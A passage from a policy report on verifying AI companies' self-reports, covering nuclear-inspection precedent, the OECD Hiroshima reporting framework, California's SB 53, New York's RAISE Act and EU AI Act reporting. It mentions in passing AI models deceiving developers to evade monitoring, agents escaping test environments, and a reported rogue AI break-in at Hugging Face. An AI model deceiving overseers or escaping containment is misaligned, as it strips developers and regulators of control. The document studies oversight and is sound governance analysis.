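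Those gaps matter because the problem has recurred with HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas whose emissions do not match what countries report. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) calls the discrepancies in this family of gases one of the more contentious subjects at that year's meeting. The existing measurements also depend heavily on the United States. IISD reported that when NRDC warned in July 2025 of cuts at the American agencies that take them, several delegations cautioned against leaving "just one country to do the heavy lifting".

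### Iraq's nuclear declarations

Iraq ratified the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons in 1969 and so promised not to build nuclear weapons. Under an agreement that took effect in 1972, it had to declare all its nuclear material, and the facilities that held it, to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA inspectors then checked the material against the declarations. They could in principle request a special inspection of other sites, but in practice they went to the ones Iraq had declared.

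In the 1980s Iraq declared research reactors and their fuel at Tuwaitha, a large nuclear site near Baghdad. Inspectors came about twice a year and found the declared fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, in part with electromagnetic machines called calutrons. Some of this work took place in other buildings at Tuwaitha, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter. Iraq's declarations were largely accurate but left out the weapons programme, and checking the declared items more carefully would not have revealed it.

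Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War gave inspectors much wider access. In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare anything related to nuclear weapons and to let inspectors go wherever they needed to. Iraq at first denied having anything to declare. In June, inspectors followed leads from a defector and American satellite images to a military site, where guards refused to let them in. The inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. Iraq admitted to its enrichment work in July, and in September inspectors found documents on the design of a weapon.

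The programme had taken about a decade to uncover, and the inspectors still did not know all of it. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a large collection of documents and admitted that in 1990 it had started a crash programme to make a bomb from the reactor fuel that the IAEA was inspecting.

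The IAEA's inspectors had concentrated on whether a declaration was correct, and the agency responded by having them also judge whether it was complete. In May 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states can add to their existing ones. A state that accepts it must describe its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, as well as related research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, sometimes at two hours' notice, and take swabs that may reveal traces of undeclared enrichment. More than 140 states have brought such a protocol into force, but the IAEA cannot impose it on the rest.

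The discovery also damaged the credibility of Iraq's later declarations. Iraq continued to obstruct inspectors through the 1990s, and many governments took this as a sign that it was still hiding weapons. After the 2003 invasion, however, American-led search teams found no revived nuclear programme. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives another reason for the obstruction, Saddam Hussein's fear that inspections would expose his security apparatus to foreign enemies. A refusal to cooperate with inspectors is therefore ambiguous evidence, and an AI company might also refuse to protect something other than what the inspectors are looking for.

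### Which of these checks AI has

Harack and colleagues compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to work out how states could check one another's compliance with an AI agreement. Keeping a scientific panel informed is a more modest aim, but it faces many of the same obstacles.

AI has only a partial counterpart to the air measurements in Hawaii that detected the banned CFC-11. Chips are physical objects, and satellites or intelligence services can reveal roughly how much a country is investing in computing and electricity. But outsiders cannot reliably tell what the chips are doing, and Harack and colleagues conclude that observation from a distance cannot by itself verify compliance with rules on AI development. A data centre's power consumption shows that a company is computing something, but not whether a model failed a safety test or broke out of its test environment.

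Inspections of the kind Iraq's case suggests could work for AI, but they do not yet exist. According to Harack and colleagues, the main obstacle is that inspectors may learn more than they need to. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors would have to examine civilian biotechnology companies and might see their trade secrets. AI companies have similar secrets, and many of their models also have military uses. The proposed solution is to install special hardware in data centres and to build a jointly verified data centre, where computers could check compliance without revealing other information.

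Harack and colleagues think that states cannot verify rules on data centre computations today but could do so after about five years of serious effort. Their deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technology make this estimate less speculative, but it depends on political will that governments have yet to show. In the meantime, the nearest precedent may be confidence-building measures, such as those under the Biological Weapons Convention. Harack and colleagues consider these measures useful where no agreed regime exists, but note that they were not designed to be verifiable. Most voluntary reports by AI companies are not designed to be verifiable either.

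Even inspectors with good access would face the other problem that arose in Iraq. A company can prove that a model has an ability by demonstrating it, but proving that no more capable model is in use anywhere in the company is much harder. Harack and colleagues recommend starting from declarations, because they contain specific claims that inspectors can test, and searching separately for omissions and inconsistencies. The Additional Protocol follows the same logic. Applied to AI, this approach would favour reports that list every model in internal use over reports that describe only the most important ones.

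Of the checks on self-reports in the older systems, insiders have the clearest counterpart in AI. AI companies need accurate test results and logs for their own work, much as Soviet planners needed true catch figures. Harack and colleagues include access to personnel among the possible tools of verification, but they note that a team can give a credible account only of its own work and cannot show that no other team is doing something different. The Soviet records were so informative because they covered whole fleets over many seasons, which was more than any single whaler could have known.

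## The OECD's Hiroshima reporting framework

The OECD runs a standing framework for voluntary self-reports by AI companies on behalf of the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of seven large industrial democracies. Companies answer a questionnaire about how they manage the risks of their AI, and the OECD publishes the answers online.

### From a code of conduct to a questionnaire

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023. That December their digital ministers adopted a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. It lists 11 actions, such as identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping people recognise AI-generated content. In March 2024 the G7 agreed to monitor how organisations applied the code and asked the OECD for a way to do so. Twenty organisations in 10 countries tested a draft questionnaire that summer,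 according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. The OECD opened the final version in February 2025, at the time of the AI summit in Paris.

The first version had 39 questions in seven parts:

- how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks;
- how it manages those risks and secures its information;
- what it publishes about its advanced AI systems;
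- how it governs itself and handles incidents;
- how it labels or traces AI-generated content;
- what research on AI safety it carries out or pays for;
- how it advances "human and global interests".

These questions mostly concern a company's practices, so a company can explain how it tests its models for dangerous abilities without giving any test results. The OECD's guide for companies, *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process), estimates that the work takes three to four hours and asks companies to leave out confidential data. Kolt and colleagues, by contrast, wanted governments to receive the confidential material too.

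Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI may report if it is in a country that belongs to the OECD or the intergovernmental Global Partnership on AI, or that has signed up to the OECD's recommendation on AI.

According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, each organisation must attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff then check that the organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not "assess or verify the substance" of its report. The OECD displays the organisation's name and logo, but states that doing so neither endorses the organisation nor certifies that it follows the code.

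The OECD can remove an organisation from the list on its web page if the organisation's report proves inaccurate or its conduct does not match the report. But OECD staff do not look for inaccuracies, so someone else would have to find them. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the chance of detection is low, and so is the fine, which here is removal from the list. The OECD may also ask for supporting information, which it will not publish. This is the closest the rules come to a power of inspection.

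### What the first reports contained

The OECD published the first 19 reports in spring 2025 and had 25 by the end of the year. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology, draws on the 24 reports received by late November 2025. It also uses 110 survey responses and interviews with some of the framework's designers, company staff and people from civil society.

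The survey is the weakest part of the evidence because its respondents were recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so it cannot show how common an opinion is. The study's analysis of the reports is more useful, since anyone can repeat it. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all submitted reports, donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the study came out. Still, the findings are not especially favorable to large companies.

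The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and a selection from Bogen and colleagues' list shows that length had little to do with the size of the organisation.

| Organisation | Country | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | United States | 60 |
| OpenAI | United States | 30 |
| Google | United States | 28 |
| MGOIT, a firm with fewer than 10 employees | Romania | 22 |
| Fayston Preparatory School | South Korea | 14 |
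| Anthropic | United States | 10 |
| Data Privacy and AI, a firm with fewer than 10 employees | Germany | 9 |

A Korean school wrote more than Anthropic did, partly because about a third of the organisations linked heavily to other pages, in some cases instead of answering. Large firms did this most, because they already had a lot of published material to link to. Bogen and colleagues suggest that the companies under the closest scrutiny, which are best able to give detail, may give less of it. Companies have an innocent reason to link, since it saves them from repeating what they have already published, but it leaves the reader to search through documents written for other purposes.

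Few reports contained numbers. Companies described red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, but rarely gave error rates or test scores that would show whether it worked. Most did not separate existing practices from those they were planning or trying out. Bogen and colleagues found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify", and attributed this partly to the questions. Many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which invites a company to confirm that it has, say, a privacy policy without giving further detail.

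The reports were also hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described their practices as a whole, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers of AI and six mainly as deployers. In answers about testing, one company may describe its general policy while another describes how it treats a single product.

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, a September 2025 analysis of 20 of the reports, is more favourable. The OECD (2025) said in its announcement that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary on the OECD's website, lists ten findings. It says, for example, that developers of highly capable models have set thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and that companies have become more willing to share lessons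 from failures. It also notes that only larger firms are trying out watermarks and similar tools, and that the reports are sometimes difficult to compare.

Both studies drew on nearly the same documents and differ mainly in how they interpret companies' answers. The OECD treats a company's statement that it does something as evidence that it does, whereas Bogen and colleagues ask what an outsider could confirm. The second approach is safer because nobody checked the answers. The OECD also describes safety research as "growing" and test methods as increasingly sophisticated, but a single round of reports is weak evidence of a trend.

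### Why participants did not want scores

Some of the people who wrote the reports have explained why they did so. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) draws on interviews with staff from 11 of the first 19 organisations. Seven of the 11 were Japanese companies, and the other four were Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes per company, and the staff spoke for themselves, not for their employers. The researchers also approached the other eight organisations, including Anthropic, but did not manage to interview them.

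The companies were writing for different readers. Some wanted to show international bodies that they followed emerging norms, or hoped to influence regulation at home. Others wrote for business customers or the public. Many found that the main benefit was internal, because departments that rarely spoke to each other had to agree on an answer. This helps explain why the reports read so differently, but it doesn't make them untrue.

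At a meeting they held in Tokyo in June 2025, Ema and colleagues showed participants criteria for judging the reports and a sample ranking. Some participants objected strongly that rankings would penalise honesty and put companies off taking part, a complaint the OECD also heard. Ema and colleagues largely agreed. They cited Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being good once people start aiming at it, and proposed that companies should get credit simply for reporting, while audits could take place elsewhere.

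The objection to ranking companies by their reports is reasonable as long as nobody verifies the reports. If one company admits that its tests missed a serious flaw and another writes that its testing is thorough, a ranking will probably favour the second. But Bogen and colleagues note that strong companies gain less from reporting when readers cannot compare them. Companies may also resist comparison because it would expose gaps in their practices.

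Reports can be scored without punishing candour. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores companies on whether they have disclosed particular facts. Its *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI 0 on how it acquires training data, because the company had named only broad sources, such as public internet data and data from partners. A company that disclosed an embarrassing fact would gain a point under this method. It rewards specific answers, which the Hiroshima reports mostly lack, but it cannot show whether those answers are true.

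### Who is missing

Nine of the 24 organisations were Japanese and seven American. Canada and Germany had two each, and Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one each. None came from Britain, France or Italy, although all three belong to the G7.

No Chinese developer took part in the first round either. China belongs to neither the OECD nor the Global Partnership on AI and has not signed up to the OECD's recommendation, so companies based there cannot report. This is a serious limitation for the UN's scientific panel, which has to describe AI worldwide.

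The rules also exclude organisations in some countries that support the process. Japan and its partners have gathered 57 countries and one region into a Hiroshima "Friends Group", but Bogen and colleagues found that organisations in 13 of those countries could not report. The 13 include Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, as well as Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, although the last three may qualify through the EU. The G7 could fix this by changing the eligibility rule, whereas China's absence is a political problem.

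Seventeen organisations sat on the task force that helped design the framework, but fewer than half of them had submitted a report by November 2025. Meta, Mistral AI and Databricks were among those that had not. This count slightly overstates the gap in reporting, because the task force included organisations that do not build frontier models, such as LNE, a French testing laboratory, and SaferAI, a non-profit. Meta does build them, and its staff almost certainly knew about the framework.

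### What version 2.0 changed

Few new organisations joined over the winter. The total was still 25 on 4 May 2026, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's page *Hiroshima AI Process*. On 28 May the OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework, after testing it with organisations from seven countries.

The OECD (2026) lists the main changes. Model developers, application developers and deployers now get questions suited to their role, and the form covers AI agents. Organisations can refer to tools in an OECD catalogue, and small firms should find the process simpler. Several questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation.

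This answers some of the criticism, since Bogen and colleagues had asked for more structured questions and for guidance suited to each role. They had also asked for more numbers, and for companies to state whether anyone independent had audited their answers, who did it and what they found. The OECD's list includes neither, and its rules for the pilot of version 2.0 kept the same three checks by staff. The new version makes it easier for companies to compare their practices, but it gives readers no more reason to believe what companies report.

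More than 50 organisations pledged to use version 2.0, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the rest were French, such as RATP, which runs the Paris metro. Anthropic and Google, which had both reported in 2025, were not on the list, and neither was Meta, though all three could still report without a pledge. The OECD (2026) particularly wanted to reach small and medium-sized firms, but an assessor tracking frontier models would learn more from one additional large developer's report than from the reports of a dozen small firms that use its products.

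The OECD asked for reports by 1 September 2026 for its next review. It received 31 between June and September, according to its 23 November blog post, *Inside AI risk management*. The full analysis has not yet been published and will now include reports submitted up to 15 January 2027. Because reporting is yearly, a change in a company's practice can go unreported for months.

A second post, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, uses the new format to produce counts that would have been hard to get from the free text of 2025. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy AI agents. Of those 26, 20 report specific practices for identifying the risks and six report none. Only eight describe assessments that go beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems it can reach.

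The counts still measure only what companies state, so a company whose agents escape from a test environment could truthfully have ticked the same box as one whose agents stay inside it.

Version 2.0 may also lead companies to publish more of their existing evidence. In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, two researchers at CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, calculate that 80% of version 2.0's questions touch on matters that EU rules cover. The questions and the rules align strongly or partly in 58% of those cases, or a little under half of all the questions. A company that has prepared evidence for European regulators could therefore reuse much of it in a public report.

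### What companies disclose without the framework

Most companies that use AI have never filled in the OECD's form, but researchers have studied what they disclose elsewhere. UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation examined 2,972 companies in 11 sectors, using public documents and survey responses. According to Digital Watch's summary, *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, about 44% of the companies state publicly that they have an AI strategy or guidelines, but only 13% claim to follow a formal framework for governing AI. About 40% report that their board or a committee oversees AI, while 12.4% report having a policy to ensure human oversight of AI systems. 72% report no assessment of AI's impact of any kind.

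A company may have assessed its AI without reporting that it did, so these figures measure only what companies disclose. Still, as in the Hiroshima reports, companies are more willing to report that a committee or strategy exists than to explain what happens when someone uses the system.

Companies are also selective about which risks they mention. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for 24 kinds of AI risk. Of the top 100, 32% acknowledged none. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The sample excluded several leading developers that were not publicly listed at the time. Saeri and colleagues recommend that reporting frameworks ask each company which risks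 it faces and what it does about each one, which would make awkward risks harder to omit.

The paper that describes the Hiroshima framework as "voluntary, self-attested and unverified" also offers the best argument for keeping it. Company reporting on climate change was also voluntary and inconsistent at first. A common framework followed in 2017, and some governments later made reporting compulsory. After Britain required listed companies to publish their emissions in annual reports, those companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. The Hiroshima framework might develop in the same way. However, companies can all measure their emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide, while AI developers have no comparable unit for the quality of a safety test.

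### One answer, and what a scientific panel could do with it

Anthropic submitted its report under the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* on 15 April 2025. The first part of the form includes a yes-or-no question on whether the organisation uses incident reports, including other organisations' reports, to help identify risks. Anthropic answered "Yes" and put a dash after it.

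Anthropic's answer that it uses incident reports is probably true, but it would also be true of a company where one employee reads a single public incident report each year, and of a company that tests every new model against all known incidents. The answer names no incident and gives no number, so even an inspector with full access to Anthropic's records would find little in it to check against them. The UN's panel could count how many companies answer "Yes", but could not conclude from those answers that any of them had learned from the incidents.

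The next question covers the measures a company uses to evaluate risk and the caveats to those measures. Anthropic answers by referring the reader to sections of its published material. Its Transparency Hub, a set of pages on its safety practices, describes consultations with experts and evaluations by independent organisations, among other methods. A panel member can follow the link, but OECD staff check only that a link opens, and Anthropic can rewrite its web pages at any time. Someone who cites the answer in 2027 may therefore be relying on text written after 2025.

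OpenAI's answer to the question about how it classifies risks is more useful. It describes the company's Preparedness Framework, under which a model that scores "High" for a dangerous capability must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A panel could quote this as OpenAI's stated policy and later check whether the company followed it when releasing a particular model, but it would need evidence from outside the report.

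A scientific panel could therefore use the Hiroshima reports to describe what companies claim to do, count how many make each claim, and collect commitments to test later. It would learn very little from them about what the newest models can do, how much computing power went into them, what has gone wrong, or how companies use AI internally. Verifying the reports would not be enough to change this, because the OECD asks for little of that information.

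The OECD could ask better questions at almost no extra cost. Instead of the yes-or-no question, it could ask how many incidents a company had recorded in the past year, how many had affected outside systems, and how the company had searched for them. The search method matters because a search can miss incidents, as Anthropic's first search of its own records did in 2026. The OECD could then use its existing right to request unpublished information to ask a few companies each year for the records behind their figures.

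## Compulsory reports in California and the European Union

California and the EU require developers of the most capable AI models to report on those models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Unlike the OECD, both governments can fine a company that does not report. They differ in how much a company must disclose and in whether officials can check what it discloses.

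### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The count includes fine-tuning and other later training. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

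California's law does not require companies to report their computing power. Each company determines for itself whether it has crossed the threshold, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the state has no register of the developers the law covers. Because such thresholds become outdated, a state department must recommend by January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definitions. It must consider whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered.

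A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its handling of risks from internal use. The company chooses what to promise in the framework, but the law then requires it to keep those promises. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

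Companies must also publish a report when they release a new model or substantially modify an old one. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Companies can redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but they must describe the kind of material removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. A model that only employees use needs no report, because the duty begins when a company makes the model available to others.

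Large developers must send confidential summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the California Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that handles disasters. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

All frontier developers must tell the same agency about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law counts four kinds of event:

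- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

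Only the last of these can apply before anyone is harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model, the company would have to report the theft under the first item only if someone was hurt as a result. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the threshold either.

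The incident form is also short. It covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. A company could complete it without attaching a log or mentioning any warnings its staff had seen.

Only California's attorney general can sue over a breach, for up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers must report incidents but face no fine under that clause if they don't. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

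### Protection for insiders

SB 53 forbids companies from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

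SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed it, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer on another team who came across altered test results would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. This limit could matter, because biologists rather than inspectors preserved many of the true Soviet whaling figures.

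The public will learn little from the confidential material. California's public records law does not apply to incident reports, internal-use summaries or employees' reports. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must send them one on what employees have reported. The information in both will be anonymised and combined, so the report on incidents may contain very little if the office has received only two or three incident reports.

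### "Trust but verify"

The idea behind SB 53 comes from a report by an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) bases its principles on an ethos of "trust but verify". In July 2025, the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, announced that he had expanded the bill to follow the group's approach (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

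*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report from November 2026, explains the reasoning. AI companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies should then verify what the companies claim. The law is meant mainly to produce evidence for later policy, which would ease the evidence dilemma that the UN's scientific panel describes.

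SB 53 currently relies much more on trust than on verification. Kwon and Casper find no independent verification mechanism in it, and note that the state receives summaries of risk assessments without the underlying test data. The statute does not authorize the Office of Emergency Services to test a model, visit a company or demand its logs. The attorney general could seek records in a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect a violation.

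Singer and colleagues say that California still has to strengthen the network of organisations able to evaluate AI systems, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. SB 53 is weakest on the last of these, because automated research would take place inside the companies, where the law requires only summaries. Several of the report's contributors have since moved to bodies with a stake in the law. The report discloses that one writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and that one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

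### New York, Illinois and California's next steps

Two other states have followed California. John Bailey's comparison of the three laws, *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), describes them all as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. He considers compulsory transparency the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) calls the differences between the two states' laws minor but meaningful.

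New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, a period that can start as soon as they reasonably believe one has occurred. Large developers must also register with the state, which at least gives officials a list of companies to monitor. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first annual summary is due in 2028. Kwon and Casper note that the act contains no whistleblower protections.

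Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires large developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. No other American jurisdiction imposes this duty, according to Dunne (2026) in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates had wanted the same provision in the two earlier laws, but the final versions left it out.

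A future federal standard could replace some of these duties. All three states allow developers to meet certain obligations by complying with substantially equivalent federal rules, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. Under California's version, the federal rule does not need to require incident reports to the state, so California could stop receiving them.

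California has also begun to add verification to its approach. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) summarises two recent laws. SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029, but neither law requires companies to be audited.

On 18 November 2026 Newsom released recommendations that would make checks compulsory. His office's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists the main ones. The state would set baseline safety standards, and companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. They would have to report more kinds of incident and prepare verified ways to shut down their models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful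 AI. These are proposals, and Moses notes that a new Californian law usually takes effect in the January after it passes.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can add other models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

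Independent experts prepared a code of practice that turns these duties into procedures. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed to it, according to Hill (2025) in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign. CSET explains that regulators will assume a company that follows the code complies with the Act, while other companies have to prove their compliance in some other way.

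The European Commission's list of signatories has 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the reporting duties discussed here. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign. No Chinese developer is on the list.

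Before placing a model on the market, a signatory sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules. This report has to cover much more than the Californian one. The company must justify why it considers the risks acceptable and state the conditions under which that judgement would no longer hold. It must provide all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, explain how it ran and scored the tests, and describe what access its own testers and outside evaluators had. It also outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

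The company must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. This gives officials some raw evidence. If a company reports that its model refused to help with a dangerous experiment, they can read several of the answers and judge whether the model really refused or merely answered badly. The company must also provide all relevant results, so leaving out a bad one breaches the code, though officials would still have to discover the omission.

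The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP. It has ten days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the two-day limit applies even when the company only reasonably suspects that its model was the cause. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that the duties to track and report incidents cover a model's whole life, including before release.

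Companies still have some room for interpretation. The law firm Latham & Watkins observed in 2025 that the code left the criteria for reporting serious incidents open. That November, the Commission published a template meant to make the reports more consistent, according to MLex (2025).

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market when the rules began to apply, enforcement starts a year later.

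### The two systems side by side

| | California (SB 53) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|
| What companies report | Safety framework; summary of risks for each released model; summaries of risks from internal use; critical safety incidents | Safety framework; detailed report on each model, with test results and samples; serious incidents |
| To whom | The public (framework and model reports); Office of Emergency Services (internal use and incidents) | AI Office |
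| How soon | Model report by the day of release; internal use every three months or on a schedule the company sets; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Model report before release; framework updates within five business days; incidents within two to 15 days |
| What the public sees | Frameworks and model reports, with redactions; anonymised annual summary of incidents from 2027 | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
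| Who can check | Attorney general, through legal action | AI Office, which can request information and evaluate models; outside evaluators to whom companies give access |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

An assessor without special access would get more information from California's SB 53 than from the EU's rules, because California gives the public more. EU officials receive more information than California's do, however, and they hold the better evidence.

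Signatories to the code also agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to a model's most capable released version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. A company can normally delay publication of an evaluator's findings by no more than 30 business days. This access could produce evidence that anyone can cite, but companies set the criteria for choosing the evaluators, and they do not have to provide access if a model is similarly safe to one they have already assessed.

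The EU's fines give companies a much stronger incentive not to hide violations than California's do. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine is $1 million in California (0.01% of revenue) and $300 million in the EU (3%). If the company puts its chance of being caught at 20%, the expected fine for hiding one violation is up to $200,000 in California and up to $60 million in the EU. By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, the Californian fine alone would persuade few large companies to report something embarrassing. The threat of bad publicity might persuade more, but most of what California receives is confidential.

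### Internal use under both laws

Both laws mention internal use but leave companies to decide what to report about it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code specifies what information about internal use companies must provide. The EU's Model Report must describe how a company has used the model, including to develop other models, but the report is due only when the model goes on the market. Kwon and Casper find that until then the AI Office depends mainly on the company's general framework. In California, frameworks must explain how a company reviews risks before it uses a model "extensively" internally, but the law does not define "extensively".

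Internal models also change continuously, since a company can retrain one every week and connect it to new tools. Kwon and Casper point out that neither American state defines which changes would require a new disclosure between the regular reports. A quarterly summary could therefore be out of date by the time an official reads it.

Charnock and colleagues propose questions that would fit into either system without changing the law. A regulator could ask what share of the computing power a company uses to run models goes to internal ones, and whether those models typically work without human direction for minutes, hours or days. It could also ask what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tried to make a model fool its own monitors. The answers would be numbers or specific facts, so an inspector could check them against the company's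 records. Companies would give the sensitive details only to regulators and trusted outsiders, and publish summaries.

### How companies have complied

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that it was too early to assess in detail how the new rules would affect companies' practices. The best evidence since then is on whether companies tell readers when they change their safety promises, a narrow but important question. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive public versions of 12 developers' safety frameworks, commitment by commitment, and checked whether the company's own changelog or announcement would have told a reader about each change.

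Eight of the revisions came with such an account, and they contained 392 material changes. For 64% of these changes, the account did not identify what had changed and in which direction, and for 30% it did not mention even the general type of commitment. Across all 12 revisions, three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies left 70% of weakened commitments unidentified, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

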